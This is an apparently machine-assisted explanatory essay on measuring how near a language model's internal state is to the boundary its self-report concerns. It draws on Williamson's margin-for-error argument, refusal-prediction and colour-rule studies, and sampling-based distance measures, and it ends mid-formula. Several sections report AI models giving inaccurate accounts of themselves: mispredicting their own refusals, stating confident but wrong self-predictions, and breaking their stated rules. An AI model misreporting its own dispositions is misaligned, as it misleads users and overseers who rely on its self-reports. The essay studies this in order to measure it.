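# Measuring how close a language model's internal state lies to the boundary its self-report is about

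## Self-reports, boundaries and three patterns of error

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Users can ask a model about itself, for example whether it would help with some task, which of two options it would pick, or whether it knows who won a certain election. A self-report is the model's answer to such a question about its own state, disposition or knowledge. Some self-reports are false. The simplest way to study the false ones is to count them, but it is more informative to examine which cases they occur in, and in particular whether they are concentrated in cases where the true answer was nearly the opposite one.

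Suppose a model is asked "Would you refuse this request?" about a thousand different requests, ranging from a bread recipe, through questions about poisonous fumes from cleaning products and how to pick locks, to instructions for making a nerve agent. The true answer for each request depends on what the model does when a user actually makes it, regardless of what the model said beforehand. Somewhere along the range, the true answer changes from "no" to "yes". The state boundary is the line between cases where the condition (here, refusing) holds of the model and cases where it does not. The model's self-report also switches from "no" to "yes" at some point, called the report criterion, which may not coincide with the state boundary. A request's signed distance is how far it lies from the state boundary, positive on the side where the model refuses and negative on the side where it helps.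 Its unsigned distance is the absolute value of that number.

A self-report can be accurate even if the state it describes did not cause it. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a self-report introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. When they had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They attribute this to imitation of the many human accounts of writing in the training text. Similarly, a model could correctly predict that it would refuse the nerve agent request by relying only on the common knowledge that chatbots refuse such requests. That knowledge helps much less with a lock-picking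 question that this particular model only just refuses, which is one reason to examine cases near the state boundary separately.

### Three patterns, one error rate

Errors in self-reports can follow at least three patterns. Under uniform noise, a wrong answer is equally likely at every distance from the state boundary, so the model is as likely to misreport a clear case, such as the bread recipe, as a borderline one, such as the locks. Under systematic bias, the report criterion lies to one side of the state boundary, and the model misreports whatever falls between the two. For example, if the model reports refusing only when a request is well inside the range it refuses, it falsely answers "no" for every refusal in the gap. Under error clustering, errors occur on both sides of the state boundary and become rarer with distance from it.

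The following counts are invented. Each is the number of false self-reports in a group of a hundred requests, with the thousand requests divided into ten groups by signed distance.

| Signed distance | Uniform noise | Systematic bias | Error clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| −2 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| −1 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| +1 | 10 | 100 | 30 |
| +2 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
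| +3 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| +4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| +5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three columns contain a hundred errors in a thousand, so accuracy is 90% in each and cannot distinguish them. Splitting the errors by direction identifies the biased model, which gives a hundred false "no" answers and no false "yes" answers. The other two columns contain fifty of each, so the split cannot separate uniform noise from error clustering. Unsigned distance separates uniform noise from the other two patterns, but both of those show errors concentrated close to the state boundary, so a displaced report criterion can be mistaken for error clustering. Distinguishing all three requires plotting the error rate on each side of the boundary against signed distance.

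The pattern of error determines how people can use the reports. If the model is biased, they can correct for the displacement once they know its size. If the errors are clustered, they can trust the reports about clear cases and check the close ones by hand. If the noise is uniform, they have to doubt every report, even one about a clear case such as bread.

### From hidden state to answer

To measure distance inside a model one needs a few facts about how it produces an answer. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates every list in the light of the text before it. The list at a given layer and a given position in the text is a hidden state. From the last layer's hidden state at the final position the model computes one score for every token in its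 vocabulary. These scores are logits. They can be any real numbers, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the sampling temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. Suppose the only possible tokens are "yes" and "no", with logits of 3 and 2. The probability of "yes" is then 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the token with the higher logit is always chosen. At any other setting, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. The same question can therefore get "yes" one time and "no" another, even though nothing in the model has changed.

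Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 whether its temperature, which could range from 0 to 2, was low or high. At a setting of 0.5, the model correctly answered that it was relatively low, citing the consistency of its own recent responses. At 1.5, it produced somewhat garbled prose and no accurate report. Comșa and Shanahan accept the correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, because the model inferred the temperature from text that the temperature had shaped. They offer these exchanges as illustrations and make no claim about how often the model answers correctly. Both settings are also well away from the middle of the range, so the exchanges do not show how accurate such reports are near the boundary between "low" and "high".

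The refusal question is also complicated because the model processes a different text when a user asks "Would you refuse this request?" than when a user makes the request. The two texts produce different hidden states and logits, so any agreement between the report and the behaviour has to come from what the two computations share.

### The cold morning

Close cases are hard, which is a loose reason to expect errors to cluster near the boundary. An argument from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, also bears on this expectation. It began as an argument about people's access to their own minds. The philosopher Timothy Williamson published a general version in "Cognitive Homelessness" (1996), and it became a central part of his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000).

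The argument grew out of Williamson's work on limited powers of discrimination. *Where Did It Come From?* (Williamson, 2022) retells one of his examples, a long row of rods in order of length. We cannot tell any rod from its neighbours by eye, but we can easily tell the first from the last. From such limits he drew the margin for error principle, that we know a condition holds only if it also holds in all sufficiently similar cases. Someone who cannot distinguish a rod just over a metre long from one just under a metre does not know, by looking, that the longer one exceeds a metre.

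Williamson then turned the principle on the mind. He calls a condition luminous if, whenever it holds of a person, that person is in a position to know that it does. Feeling cold looks like a good candidate. So imagine a woman who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. She attends to how cold she feels all morning, so that whatever she is in a position to know about it she does know. Divide the morning into milliseconds. If dawn is at six, that makes some 21.6 million steps, and she notices no change in her feelings from any one step to the next. Four claims about her cannot all be true:

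1. At dawn she feels cold.
2. At noon she does not feel cold.
3. Luminosity: if she feels cold at one moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
4. Margin for error: if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, then she still feels cold a millisecond later.

She feels cold at dawn. By luminosity, she knows that she feels cold, and by the margin premise, she therefore still feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating these two steps 21.6 million times leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts the second claim. The description of the morning guarantees the first two claims, so either luminosity or the margin premise must be false. Williamson keeps the margin premise and rejects luminosity.

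The reasoning resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so even a single grain ends up counting as a heap. Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, reports Williamson's reply that the margin premise contains the word "knows" only in its first half. Such premises can therefore be chained together only by adding luminosity, which leads from feeling cold back to knowing that one feels cold. This reply shows that the premise is not obviously paradoxical, but, as Weatherson remarks, it gives no reason to believe the premise.

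The reason is that knowledge requires what philosophers call safety, meaning that someone who knows a thing could not easily have been wrong about it. A correct guess at the number a friend is thinking of is not knowledge, because the guess could easily have been wrong. Suppose the woman knows at some moment that she feels cold. A millisecond later she is almost as confident of it, on almost the same basis. If she no longer felt cold by then, that later confidence would be misplaced, and Williamson concludes that her earlier confidence would have been too unreliable for knowledge. So if she does know, she must still feel cold a millisecond later.

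### Whether safety yields the margin

In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker (2008) argues that Williamson gets this result only by assuming that people's beliefs about their feelings can fail to match those feelings even after ideal reflection, which no defender of luminosity would grant. Safety in its ordinary form requires only that there be no false beliefs in similar cases. The margin premise also requires the condition itself to hold in those cases, whether or not anyone still believes that it does. If the woman stops believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold, she never has a false belief about it that morning, so her last true belief is safe by the ordinary standard.

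One could repair the derivation by adding the premise that if she believes at one moment that she feels cold, she still believes it at the next. But applied repeatedly from dawn, this premise implies that she believes at noon that she feels cold. Berker rejects it as another version of the heap paradox, which exploits the vagueness of "believes" instead of "heap". Weatherson adds that the belief and the feeling might match perfectly because the same brain state could be both the feeling of cold and the belief that one feels cold, in which case the belief could not outlast the feeling.

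Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, agrees that the added premise is false and replaces it with a weaker one, that people who believe something in one case have some disposition to believe it in a very similar case. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it holds a lot of marbles has some disposition to believe the same of a jar of 999, even if the belief sometimes fails to form. Likewise, the woman may by luck drop her belief exactly on time this morning, but she could easily have held it a moment longer while feeling just the same. Safety depends on what could easily have happened as well as what did, so this possible false belief is enough to stop her last true belief from being knowledge. The derivation therefore no longer needs the claim that belief persists from each millisecond to the next.

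Berker had considered a version of this move and thought it led to an absurd result. Repeated enough times, it implies that there could be a person who feels as hot as she would at the centre of the sun and believes that she feels cold. Srinivasan answers that the two ends of a long chain need not be similar, even if each case is similar to the next, as with the row of rods. The person at the end of the chain may have undergone prolonged psychological priming, or have a philosophical theory that makes her distrust her own feelings, and such a remote case does not threaten what ordinary people know. This reply seems sufficient, except against those who hold that the feeling and the belief must always match.

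In reply, Williamson and Srinivasan use a stricter, confidence-based form of safety. If a person knows something, it must also be true in any similar case in which she is only slightly less confident of it, even if that lower confidence falls short of belief. Berker's counterexample measures a woman's feeling of cold in an invented unit, the freezon. Her feeling falls from 50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon, while her confidence that she feels cold falls in step from 1 to 0. She stops believing that she feels cold exactly when she stops feeling cold. Under the stricter rule, she doesn't know that she feels cold just before that point, although Berker says her beliefs look as reliable as beliefs could be.

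Srinivasan disputes that description with the example of Henry, whose confidence that a glass is at least half full equals the fraction of the glass that is full. He is still 20% confident when the glass is only a fifth full, so nobody would call him an ideal judge. Her harder case is Henrietta, who watches glasses drain and is extremely confident either way in all the clear cases. She comes to believe that a glass is half empty at exactly the right point, when her confidence reaches 80%. An instant earlier, she was 79% confident and the claim was false. Srinivasan thinks that Henrietta does not yet know that the glass is half empty when it reaches that point, because someone who is 79% confident of a falsehood has some tendency to act on it.

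Much depends on whether nearly believing a nearby falsehood spoils knowledge, and intuitions differ. Berker has a good example of why it might not: a warning light that turns red above a certain temperature. No physical light changes colour instantaneously, yet people rightly rely on such lights. Srinivasan allows that a creature whose confidence jumped from 0 to 80% at the boundary could have luminous states, but claims only that people are not like that. The disposition to believe alike in similar cases is an empirical assumption about human beings, and one would have to test it for a language model. At sampling temperature zero, a model's stated answer does jump from "no" to "yes", while the underlying logits may change only slightly. But the probability of "yes" is not necessarily confidence in Williamson's sense, which is how far someone relies on a claim as a premise in reasoning. He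 distinguishes this from the odds at which she would bet.

### From knowledge to belief

A self-report is closer to an expression of belief than to proof of knowledge, so it matters whether margin arguments also work for belief. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, argues that they do not carry over in any simple way. He starts from another of Williamson's arguments, in which Mr. Magoo looks at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. Magoo knows that his eyesight has a margin of error: if the tree is 2 inches tall, he does not know that it is not 1 inch tall, and so on for every height. He also knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall. Suppose that whenever he knows something he knows that he knows it, and that he knows whatever follows from what he knows. Then he can work out that the tree is not 2 inches tall, then that it is not 3, and after 663 more rounds he would know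 that it is not 666 inches tall. Since nobody can know a falsehood, one of the assumptions must be false.

If "believes" replaces "knows" throughout, Magoo ends up believing that the tree is not 666 inches tall. He is mistaken, but this does not produce the contradiction in the original argument, because a belief can be false.

The cold-morning argument cannot be answered so easily, because one can restate it for a person whose belief that she feels cold fades over the morning and ask whether she always knows that she has the belief. De Rizzo's answer draws on theories of how people learn what they believe. On one popular view, a person finds out whether she believes it will rain by considering the weather, not her own mind. If second-order beliefs (beliefs about one's beliefs) arise in this way, her confidence that she has the belief might jump from 0 to 1 exactly when the belief forms.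 The strict safety rule would then not apply, because there would be no similar case with only slightly less confidence. Alternatively, her confidence that she believes it will rain might match her confidence that it will rain at every level, as a display matches a thermometer's reading. De Rizzo thinks it pointless to demand a margin when the match is so close. His evidence that people form second-order beliefs in either way is indirect, a correlation between confidence and accuracy in perception experiments, and he says that it does not settle the question.

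A model should therefore make few errors near the state boundary if its answer to "Would you refuse this request?" draws on the same internal quantity that produces the refusal, as the display draws on the thermometer. If it instead answers from a rough impression of the request's type, it should make mistakes on both sides of the boundary. De Rizzo's argument depends on a necessary tie between a belief and the belief about it. A refusal and the report of it come from separate runs on different texts, so such a tie between them would have to be demonstrated.

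### Which cases are close

The principle applies to sufficiently similar cases, but neither Williamson nor his defenders say in general which cases those are. Williamson's example compares moments a millisecond apart, but that interval is only a convenience. He holds that judgements of similarity have to draw on judgements about what people know, and Srinivasan concedes that a determined opponent can always deny that two given cases are similar enough. She thinks that denial is too implausible to accept for the cold morning, because its neighbouring moments seem as alike as any two cases could be. Similarity is less clear in Berker's example. He asks whether someone who sees a green leaf must rule out the very similar case in which that one leaf is brown. If that case counts as close, and the mere falsity of "the leaf is green" there is enough to prevent knowledge, then hardly anyone knows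 the colour of a leaf. Many philosophers add that the belief must rest on a similar basis in both cases, but that requires an account of what makes two bases similar.

For a language model, a close case might be the same request with a word changed, the same prompt with a slightly altered hidden state, or another random draw from the same probabilities. A request may lie near the state boundary by one of these measures and far from it by another. The principle also doesn't specify how wide the margin is or how the error rate varies inside it. Given some definition of "close", we would expect errors to cluster if the model tends to answer alike in close cases, but this doesn't follow from the principle alone.

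Under the margin-for-error principle, a report near the boundary can be true without being knowledge. Srinivasan illustrates this with a sharp boundary, so that vagueness plays no part. In the example, a person is in a certain condition if and only if she experiences at least 100 units of some feeling, and she experiences exactly 100. She correctly believes that she is in the condition. At 99 units she would be disposed to believe the same and would be wrong, so her true belief at 100 is not knowledge. Similarly, a model may report that it would refuse a request that it only just refuses, and give the same report about a slightly milder wording that it would help with. An accuracy score counts the first report as correct, but by the margin-for-error standard the model did not know that it would refuse, if one can speak of a model's knowledge at all.

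## Fixing the boundary and the true answer before measuring

The first step in measuring distance is to decide where the state boundary lies and how to find out which side of it each case is on. These decisions can change the results a great deal, even for a question that looks as simple as "Would you refuse this request?" In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) put 300 requests, each in three wordings, to Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse. It then received the same request in a fresh conversation, and an automated classifier sorted the response into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Gondil used the share of a request's wordings that the model refused to decide which side of the boundary the request was on.

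Gondil also sorted the requests in advance into five levels of harm, labelling level 3 "borderline" and level 4 "likely harmful". The models refused 0.3% of the requests at level 3 and 57% at level 4, so the state boundary ran through level 4. Sonnet 4 mispredicted 9.0% of requests at level 3 and 20.7% at level 4. Gondil calls the peak at level 4 surprising, but it is less surprising if the boundary is placed according to the models' refusals.

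The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Models often decline one part of a request and help with another. Gondil's main analysis counts these partial refusals as refusals. Counting only full refusals changed accuracy by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models, but by only 0.3 for Llama, which seldom refuses in part. GPT-5.2 fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, below Llama's 79.7%, although no model's answers had changed. The stricter definition moves the state boundary but not the report criterion. Researchers should therefore fix the definition before measuring and include it in the question they ask the model.

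The true answer must also be measured over enough trials. Gondil tested each request in three wordings with one trial each, so the measured refusal rate could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Gondil found almost no requests that a model refused between 40% and 60% of the time and concluded that refusal is rarely ambiguous, but that gap comes mostly from the design.

### Separating the boundary from the criterion

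Gondil separates a model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart from its general readiness to predict refusal. The method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals. Let H be the share of refused requests for which the model had predicted refusal, and F the share of the requests it helped with for which it had also predicted refusal. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

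d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the predictions separate the two kinds of request better. The value of c is negative if the model predicts refusal too readily and positive if it predicts refusal too rarely. Llama and Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same d′ (3.29 and 3.25), but Llama had a c of −0.86 and an accuracy of 80.0%, while Sonnet had a c of +0.33 and an accuracy of 95.7%. Llama predicted correctly for 98.9% of the requests it consistently refused but only 68.7% of those it consistently helped with. A report criterion well inside the helpful side would produce this pattern.

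The exact size of Llama's displacement is uncertain. Its d′ and c imply that it wrongly predicted refusal for about 22% of the requests it helped with, whereas the 68.7% implies about 31%. Because c summarises the whole set of requests in one number, it can't identify which requests fall between the criterion and the boundary. That requires a distance for each request.

### Where the boundary lies for five kinds of self-report

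Refusal is a disposition, and other kinds of self-report need other boundaries.

| Self-report | Where the state boundary lies | How to establish the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition: "Would you refuse this?" | Requests the model refuses half the time | Make the request many times in fresh conversations |
| Preference: "Do you prefer A or B?" | Pairs from which it picks each option half the time | Offer the choice many times, in both orders |
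| Knowledge: "Do you know the answer?" | Questions it gets right at a rate fixed in advance | Ask the question itself many times and mark the answers |
| Activation level: "Is this activation high or low?" | A cut-off that the experimenter sets | Read the hidden state |
| Stated rule: "How much red makes a drawing red?" | The amount at which its answers switch to "red" | Show drawings across the whole range |

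For dispositions and preferences, the natural boundary is a rate of one half, where the two outcomes are equally likely. Knowledge has no natural boundary, because a model that guesses between two options is right half the time without knowing anything. The required rate of correct answers has to be higher than half, and any particular figure is a convention. The true answer to whether a model knows something also depends on a fact outside the model. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia every time doesn't know the capital.

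For activation levels, experimenters can define the boundary themselves. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback, a neuroscience technique in which people learn to regulate their brain activity from live readings of it. They gave a model a series of sentences, each labelled to show whether the model's activation for it was high or low along some direction, and tested whether the model could label new sentences. One direction was the one that best separated sentences by moral value. The true answer is still the activation label, which sometimes differs from the human judgement of a sentence's morality, so a model that labelled by morality alone would get many sentences right but mislabel those where the two differ.

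Alternatively, the experimenter can create the state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) injects the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and then looks for its influence on what the model reports. The experimenter knows whether the concept is present before the model says anything, and the boundary is between no injection and some injection.

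### A stated rule and the behaviour it describes

When a model states a rule, it estimates where the boundary lies, so one can compare that estimate with the boundary directly. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) did this in *When to Call an Apple Red*. Their Graded Color Attribution dataset contains about 20,000 black-and-white line drawings in which they coloured from 0 to 100% of an object's pixels. Some objects had their usual colour, such as a red ant, some had an unusual one, such as a blue strawberry, and some were plain shapes with no usual colour. The researchers asked five models that accept images what colour each object was and what share of an object's pixels must have a colour for the object to count as that colour. The stated share is the report criterion, and the share at which the model's answers switch from "white" to the colour is the state boundary.

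GPT-5-mini broke its stated rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects with strong colour associations. This figure seems to describe the levels of coverage where it did worst, because every model followed its rule almost perfectly on blank and fully coloured drawings. Averaged over all levels, GPT-5-mini's answers about objects in their usual colour were about 25 percentage points away from perfect rule-following.

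Most violations occurred below the stated thresholds. When an object had its usual colour, all five models named that colour in most cases once it covered 20% of the pixels, while people still answered "white" about 70% of the time. This resembles the systematic bias described earlier. But four of the models (all except Claude Opus 4.6) also named a colour for 15 to 25% of completely uncoloured objects, which no threshold on coverage can explain. They presumably answered from knowledge of the objects' usual colours. On plain shapes, the models answered much as people did. Researchers therefore have to estimate the switching point separately for each type of object.

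Misjudging the coverage could also produce such violations, so Nemitz and colleagues asked the models to estimate the percentage of coloured pixels. The estimates from GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 were close to the true values, so misjudgment is unlikely to explain their violations. The other three models tended to overestimate, which may account for part of theirs.

The stated thresholds also rose with the amount of colour in the drawing. The effect was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, with slopes of 0.19 to 0.28, meaning that ten more points of coverage raised the stated threshold by about two to three points. Qwen's threshold rose from 30% for blank drawings of familiar objects to over 60% for fully coloured ones. GPT-5's slope was only 0.033 on objects in their usual colour. The drift almost disappeared when the models had to state the rule before seeing any drawing.

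In one drawing of an apple, red covered 10% of the fruit. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that followed its rules best, stated a threshold of 30, 30, 65 or 75%, depending on how Nemitz and colleagues ordered the questions. The same drawing is therefore 20 to 65 points below the boundary, depending on which stated threshold is used. For this reason, distance should be measured from the point at which the model's answers switch.

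Nemitz and colleagues also tested 173 people. Those who stated their threshold before seeing the drawings gave 60% on average but switched at about 33%, while those who stated it afterwards gave 52% and switched at about 26%. Nemitz and colleagues conclude that people follow their rules but overestimate how much of a drawing is coloured. They cite earlier findings of overestimates of 10 to 20%, which are too small to explain the whole gap of 26 or 27 points. They also report that people were over 80% faithful to the threshold inferred from their own answers, but anyone who answers consistently will score well on that measure, even if the rule they stated was wrong. The type of object made no difference to people, which is better evidence that people and models differ.

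### What the question does to the state

The people who stated a rule first also needed more colour before they named it, so being asked seems to have shifted the boundary. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) looked for a similar effect inside eight language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, and for each they trained a probe that scores how far a hidden state lies along a direction, such as the one from sad to happy responses. They take no position on whether the models experience anything.

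Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user. After every response, Martorell and Bianchi made a copy of the conversation and added a question to it, such as how happy the model was "right now, from 0 to 9". They never put the question or the rating into the original conversation. They took probe scores at three places:

- over the response before the question
- at the point where the model was about to give its rating
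- at the start of the next response in the original conversation, which followed an ordinary user message

The effect of the rating question is the difference between the second and third scores. Its median size was 3.1 standard deviations of the scores in the original conversation. On average, interest fell by 5.3 standard deviations, wellbeing by 2.8 and focus by 1.1, while impulsivity rose by 3.0. Asking about the length of the last response had much the same effect, so the shift seems to come from the request for a rating, whatever the rating is about.

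The question did not move every case by the same amount, so one cannot correct for it by subtracting a constant shift. Wellbeing scores at the start of a response in the original conversations had a correlation of 0.58 with scores at the start of the previous response, but only 0.17 with scores after the question. For focus, the correlation fell from 0.57 to zero. Cases that scored relatively high before the question often did not score relatively high after it.

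The ratings matched the later scores better. Martorell and Bianchi studied 32 model-state pairs. Among the pairs with a significant positive association, probe scores taken before the question explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in ratings, and scores taken after it explained 13.6%. These averages come from different sets of pairs, 13 before and 19 after. Across all 32 pairs, the figures were 1.0% and 8.4%. Someone who checked the ratings against only the later scores would find them moderately informative and miss that they carry almost no information about the state during the conversation.

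Even the later figure may be too favorable. The model computes its rating in the same pass that produces the hidden state, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to give. The wellbeing rating was much more closely associated with the probe's reading after the wellbeing question than after the question about length (0.33 against 0.07). Martorell and Bianchi take this to mean that the rating depends on the state the wellbeing question produces, but a probe that detected the number would give the same result.

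Martorell and Bianchi also asked how the model had felt while writing its previous response, because "right now" could refer to the moment of answering, which would make the later state the right one to compare. The association with the earlier score hardly improved, reaching at most 0.11 for any of the four states. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they also added the probe's direction to the hidden states. Adding it only before the question barely affected the rating, except for focus. Adding it from the question onwards had 68 to 104% of the effect of adding it throughout.

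These models are fairly small, and all the questions followed one template. Reports of confidence may behave differently. Martorell and Bianchi cite work by Kumaran and colleagues, who found that models form a representation of confidence while they answer and keep it until someone asks. But models may not do the same for a new kind of self-report, so distance has to be measured before asking the question. That means reading a hidden state before adding the question to the text, or measuring behaviour in a separate conversation, as Gondil did.

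### States without a natural boundary

A wellbeing score has no built-in point where "happy" begins, so experimenters usually divide the scale into levels. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) divides belief dominance, a graded measure of a belief's strength inside the model, into low, middle and high. Li and colleagues mostly used two levels and got similar results with more. But a model that calls an activation "high" in the everyday sense hasn't made an error just because the experimenter's cut-off is higher. The model needs to know where the cut-off is, and labelled examples are one way to show it.

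It also helps to repeat the test with the cut in several places. If the errors move with the cut, closeness to the boundary probably explains them. If they stay at the same activation level, something else makes those cases hard to report. Researchers can also ask the model which of two cases has the higher level. Equality is then a natural boundary, and the difference between the levels is the signed distance. If neither approach suits the state, it is better to report how closely ratings and state agree over the whole range, as Martorell and Bianchi did, and make no claim about errors near a boundary.

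### Requirements on a distance measure

Once the boundary and the true answer are fixed, a useful measure of distance should meet five requirements.

1. **It is zero at the state boundary.** Gondil's harm levels fail here, since the models almost never refused requests from the middle level.
2. **It has a sign.** Without a sign, Llama's displaced criterion could be mistaken for error clustering.
3. **It is monotone in the chance of changing sides.** The larger the distance, the less likely it should be that another sample or a slight rewording puts the case on the other side. Pixel coverage is a reasonable measure for a single object, because each drawing keeps all the coloured patches of the previous one and adds more. It is a poor measure across objects, because an apple and a pentagon with the same coverage can be at different distances from their switching points.
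4. **It comes from before the question.** Otherwise it may describe a state that the question produced.
5. **It is independent of the report.** Gondil's models gave a confidence score and a harm rating together with each prediction, and neither can serve as the distance. GPT-5.2 gave the maximum confidence of 5 in 80% of its errors, so its confidence would place most of them far from the boundary. The harm rating of the request was the best predictor of errors, with a correlation of 0.27, but a single misjudgement of the request could distort both the rating and the prediction.

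## Repeated sampling: answer consistency and semantic entropy

The most direct way to measure how far a request lies from the state boundary is to repeat it many times and count the outcomes. A request that the model refuses 50 times out of 100 seems to lie on the boundary, while one it refuses 97 times is well inside the refusing side. Counting requires neither logits nor hidden states, so it works even for commercial models that return only text.

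### Counting the answers on each side

For the question "Would you refuse this request?", the procedure is as follows.

1. Make the request itself in a fresh conversation, with no self-report question anywhere in it, and save the response.
2. Do this n times.
3. Sort each response by the side of the boundary it falls on, here refusal or help, under a definition fixed in advance.
4. Count the k responses on the positive side. The share of refusals is k/n, and the signed distance is the empirical logit:

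d = log((k + 0.5) / (n − k + 0.5))

The conversations have to be fresh because a model's output depends on all the preceding text. If the model refused the first request, a second request in the same conversation would probably be more likely to get a refusal too. The error formulas below assume that responses are independent, and these would not be.

The empirical logit estimates the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of refusals in an endless series of trials. Log odds are zero when p is one half, positive when it is higher and negative when it is lower, with no upper or lower limit. The added halves keep the estimate finite when all the responses agree. With ten responses, 5 refusals give a distance of 0, 7 give 0.76, 9 give 1.85 and 10 give 3.04. Sampling consistency, the share of responses on the majority side, is an unsigned version of the same measure, so it is 70% whether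 the model refused 7 times or 3. If the answer is a single "yes" or "no" token sampled at temperature 1, the log odds equal the difference between the two logits.

Some boundaries lie at a probability other than one half. If researchers count a model as knowing an answer when it is right at least 90% of the time, they can subtract log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, from the log odds of a correct answer so that zero again falls on the boundary.

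One can also sample the self-report, in separate conversations. The report criterion lies where half the reports are "yes". If a model refuses a request half the time but says "yes" 90% of the time when asked whether it would refuse, the criterion must lie on the side of the boundary where the model usually complies.

The share k/n has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a request exactly on the boundary, the standard error is 0.16 with ten responses and 0.05 with a hundred. Ten responses to such a request would include either three or fewer refusals or seven or more about a third of the time.

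| True share of refusals | Log odds | Standard error, n = 10 | Standard error, n = 100 | Chance that 10 responses agree | Chance that 100 responses agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 99% | 90% |

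When all the responses agree, the count gives little information about how far away the boundary is. At 95% confidence, ten refusals out of ten are compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 74%, and a hundred out of a hundred with a rate as low as 97%. For unanimous responses, the empirical logit depends only on the sample size, and is 3.04 for ten out of ten and 5.30 for a hundred out of a hundred. All requests should therefore get the same number of trials, or the ones with more trials will look further from the boundary.

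On the log-odds scale, the standard error is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)). With a hundred responses, it is 0.2 at the boundary, 0.33 when the true share is 90% and 1.0 when it is 99%. Sampling therefore distinguishes between close cases better than between clear ones. That suits a study of error clustering, because the study can put all the clear cases in one group. But small samples put some close cases on the wrong side of the boundary, which creates apparent self-report errors there.

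### Temperature

When the answer is a single token, changing the temperature rescales the distance but doesn't move the boundary. In the earlier example with logits of 3 and 2, the log odds of "yes" are 1 at a temperature of 1 and 2 at a temperature of 0.5. Requests stay in the same order by distance, but distances measured at different temperatures are not comparable. At temperature zero, sampling shows only which side of the boundary a request is on.

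With longer answers, temperature can also move the boundary itself. Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses. "Sorry" has a probability of 50%, and ten helpful openings have a probability of 5% each. At a temperature of 1, the request lies on the boundary. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales them to total 100%, so the model refuses 91% of the time. The boundary moves because all the refusals share one opening, while the helpful answers are spread over ten. Researchers should therefore sample at the temperature at which people use the model, and report it with the results.

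Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used disagreement among sampled answers to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question was correct. Higher temperatures made the answers more varied but less accurate, and prediction was best at 0.5. That is a good reason to choose 0.5 when the signal is meant to warn of wrong answers. But when a self-report is about behaviour, temperature is one of the conditions the behaviour occurs under, so changing it to improve the signal would change the true answer.

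Sampling software often has a second setting that removes unlikely tokens. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled at a temperature of 1 but kept at most 50 candidates for each token, and only as many of the most likely as they needed to cover 90% of the probability. They did not find their method particularly sensitive to such details, but a yes-or-no answer is. If "yes" has a probability of 93%, it covers the required 90% alone, so the software removes "no" and every sample is "yes". All requests where one answer has a probability above 90% therefore look equally far from the boundary, however many samples one takes.

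### Repeats and paraphrases

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty, distinguishes variation in the output, the input and the model's parameters. Repeating the same prompt varies only the output, so it measures how much the outcome depends on the random choice of tokens. Paraphrasing the prompt varies the input and measures how much the outcome depends on how the user words the request. Varying the parameters means comparing differently trained versions of a model, which seems less useful here because a self-report is about one model.

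Output and input variation can give opposite results. Suppose a request has ten wordings, and the model always refuses five of them and never refuses the other five. Repeats of any single wording would put the request far from the boundary, while one trial of each wording would put it exactly on the boundary. If p₁ to p₁₀ are the refusal rates of the wordings and p̄ is their mean, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

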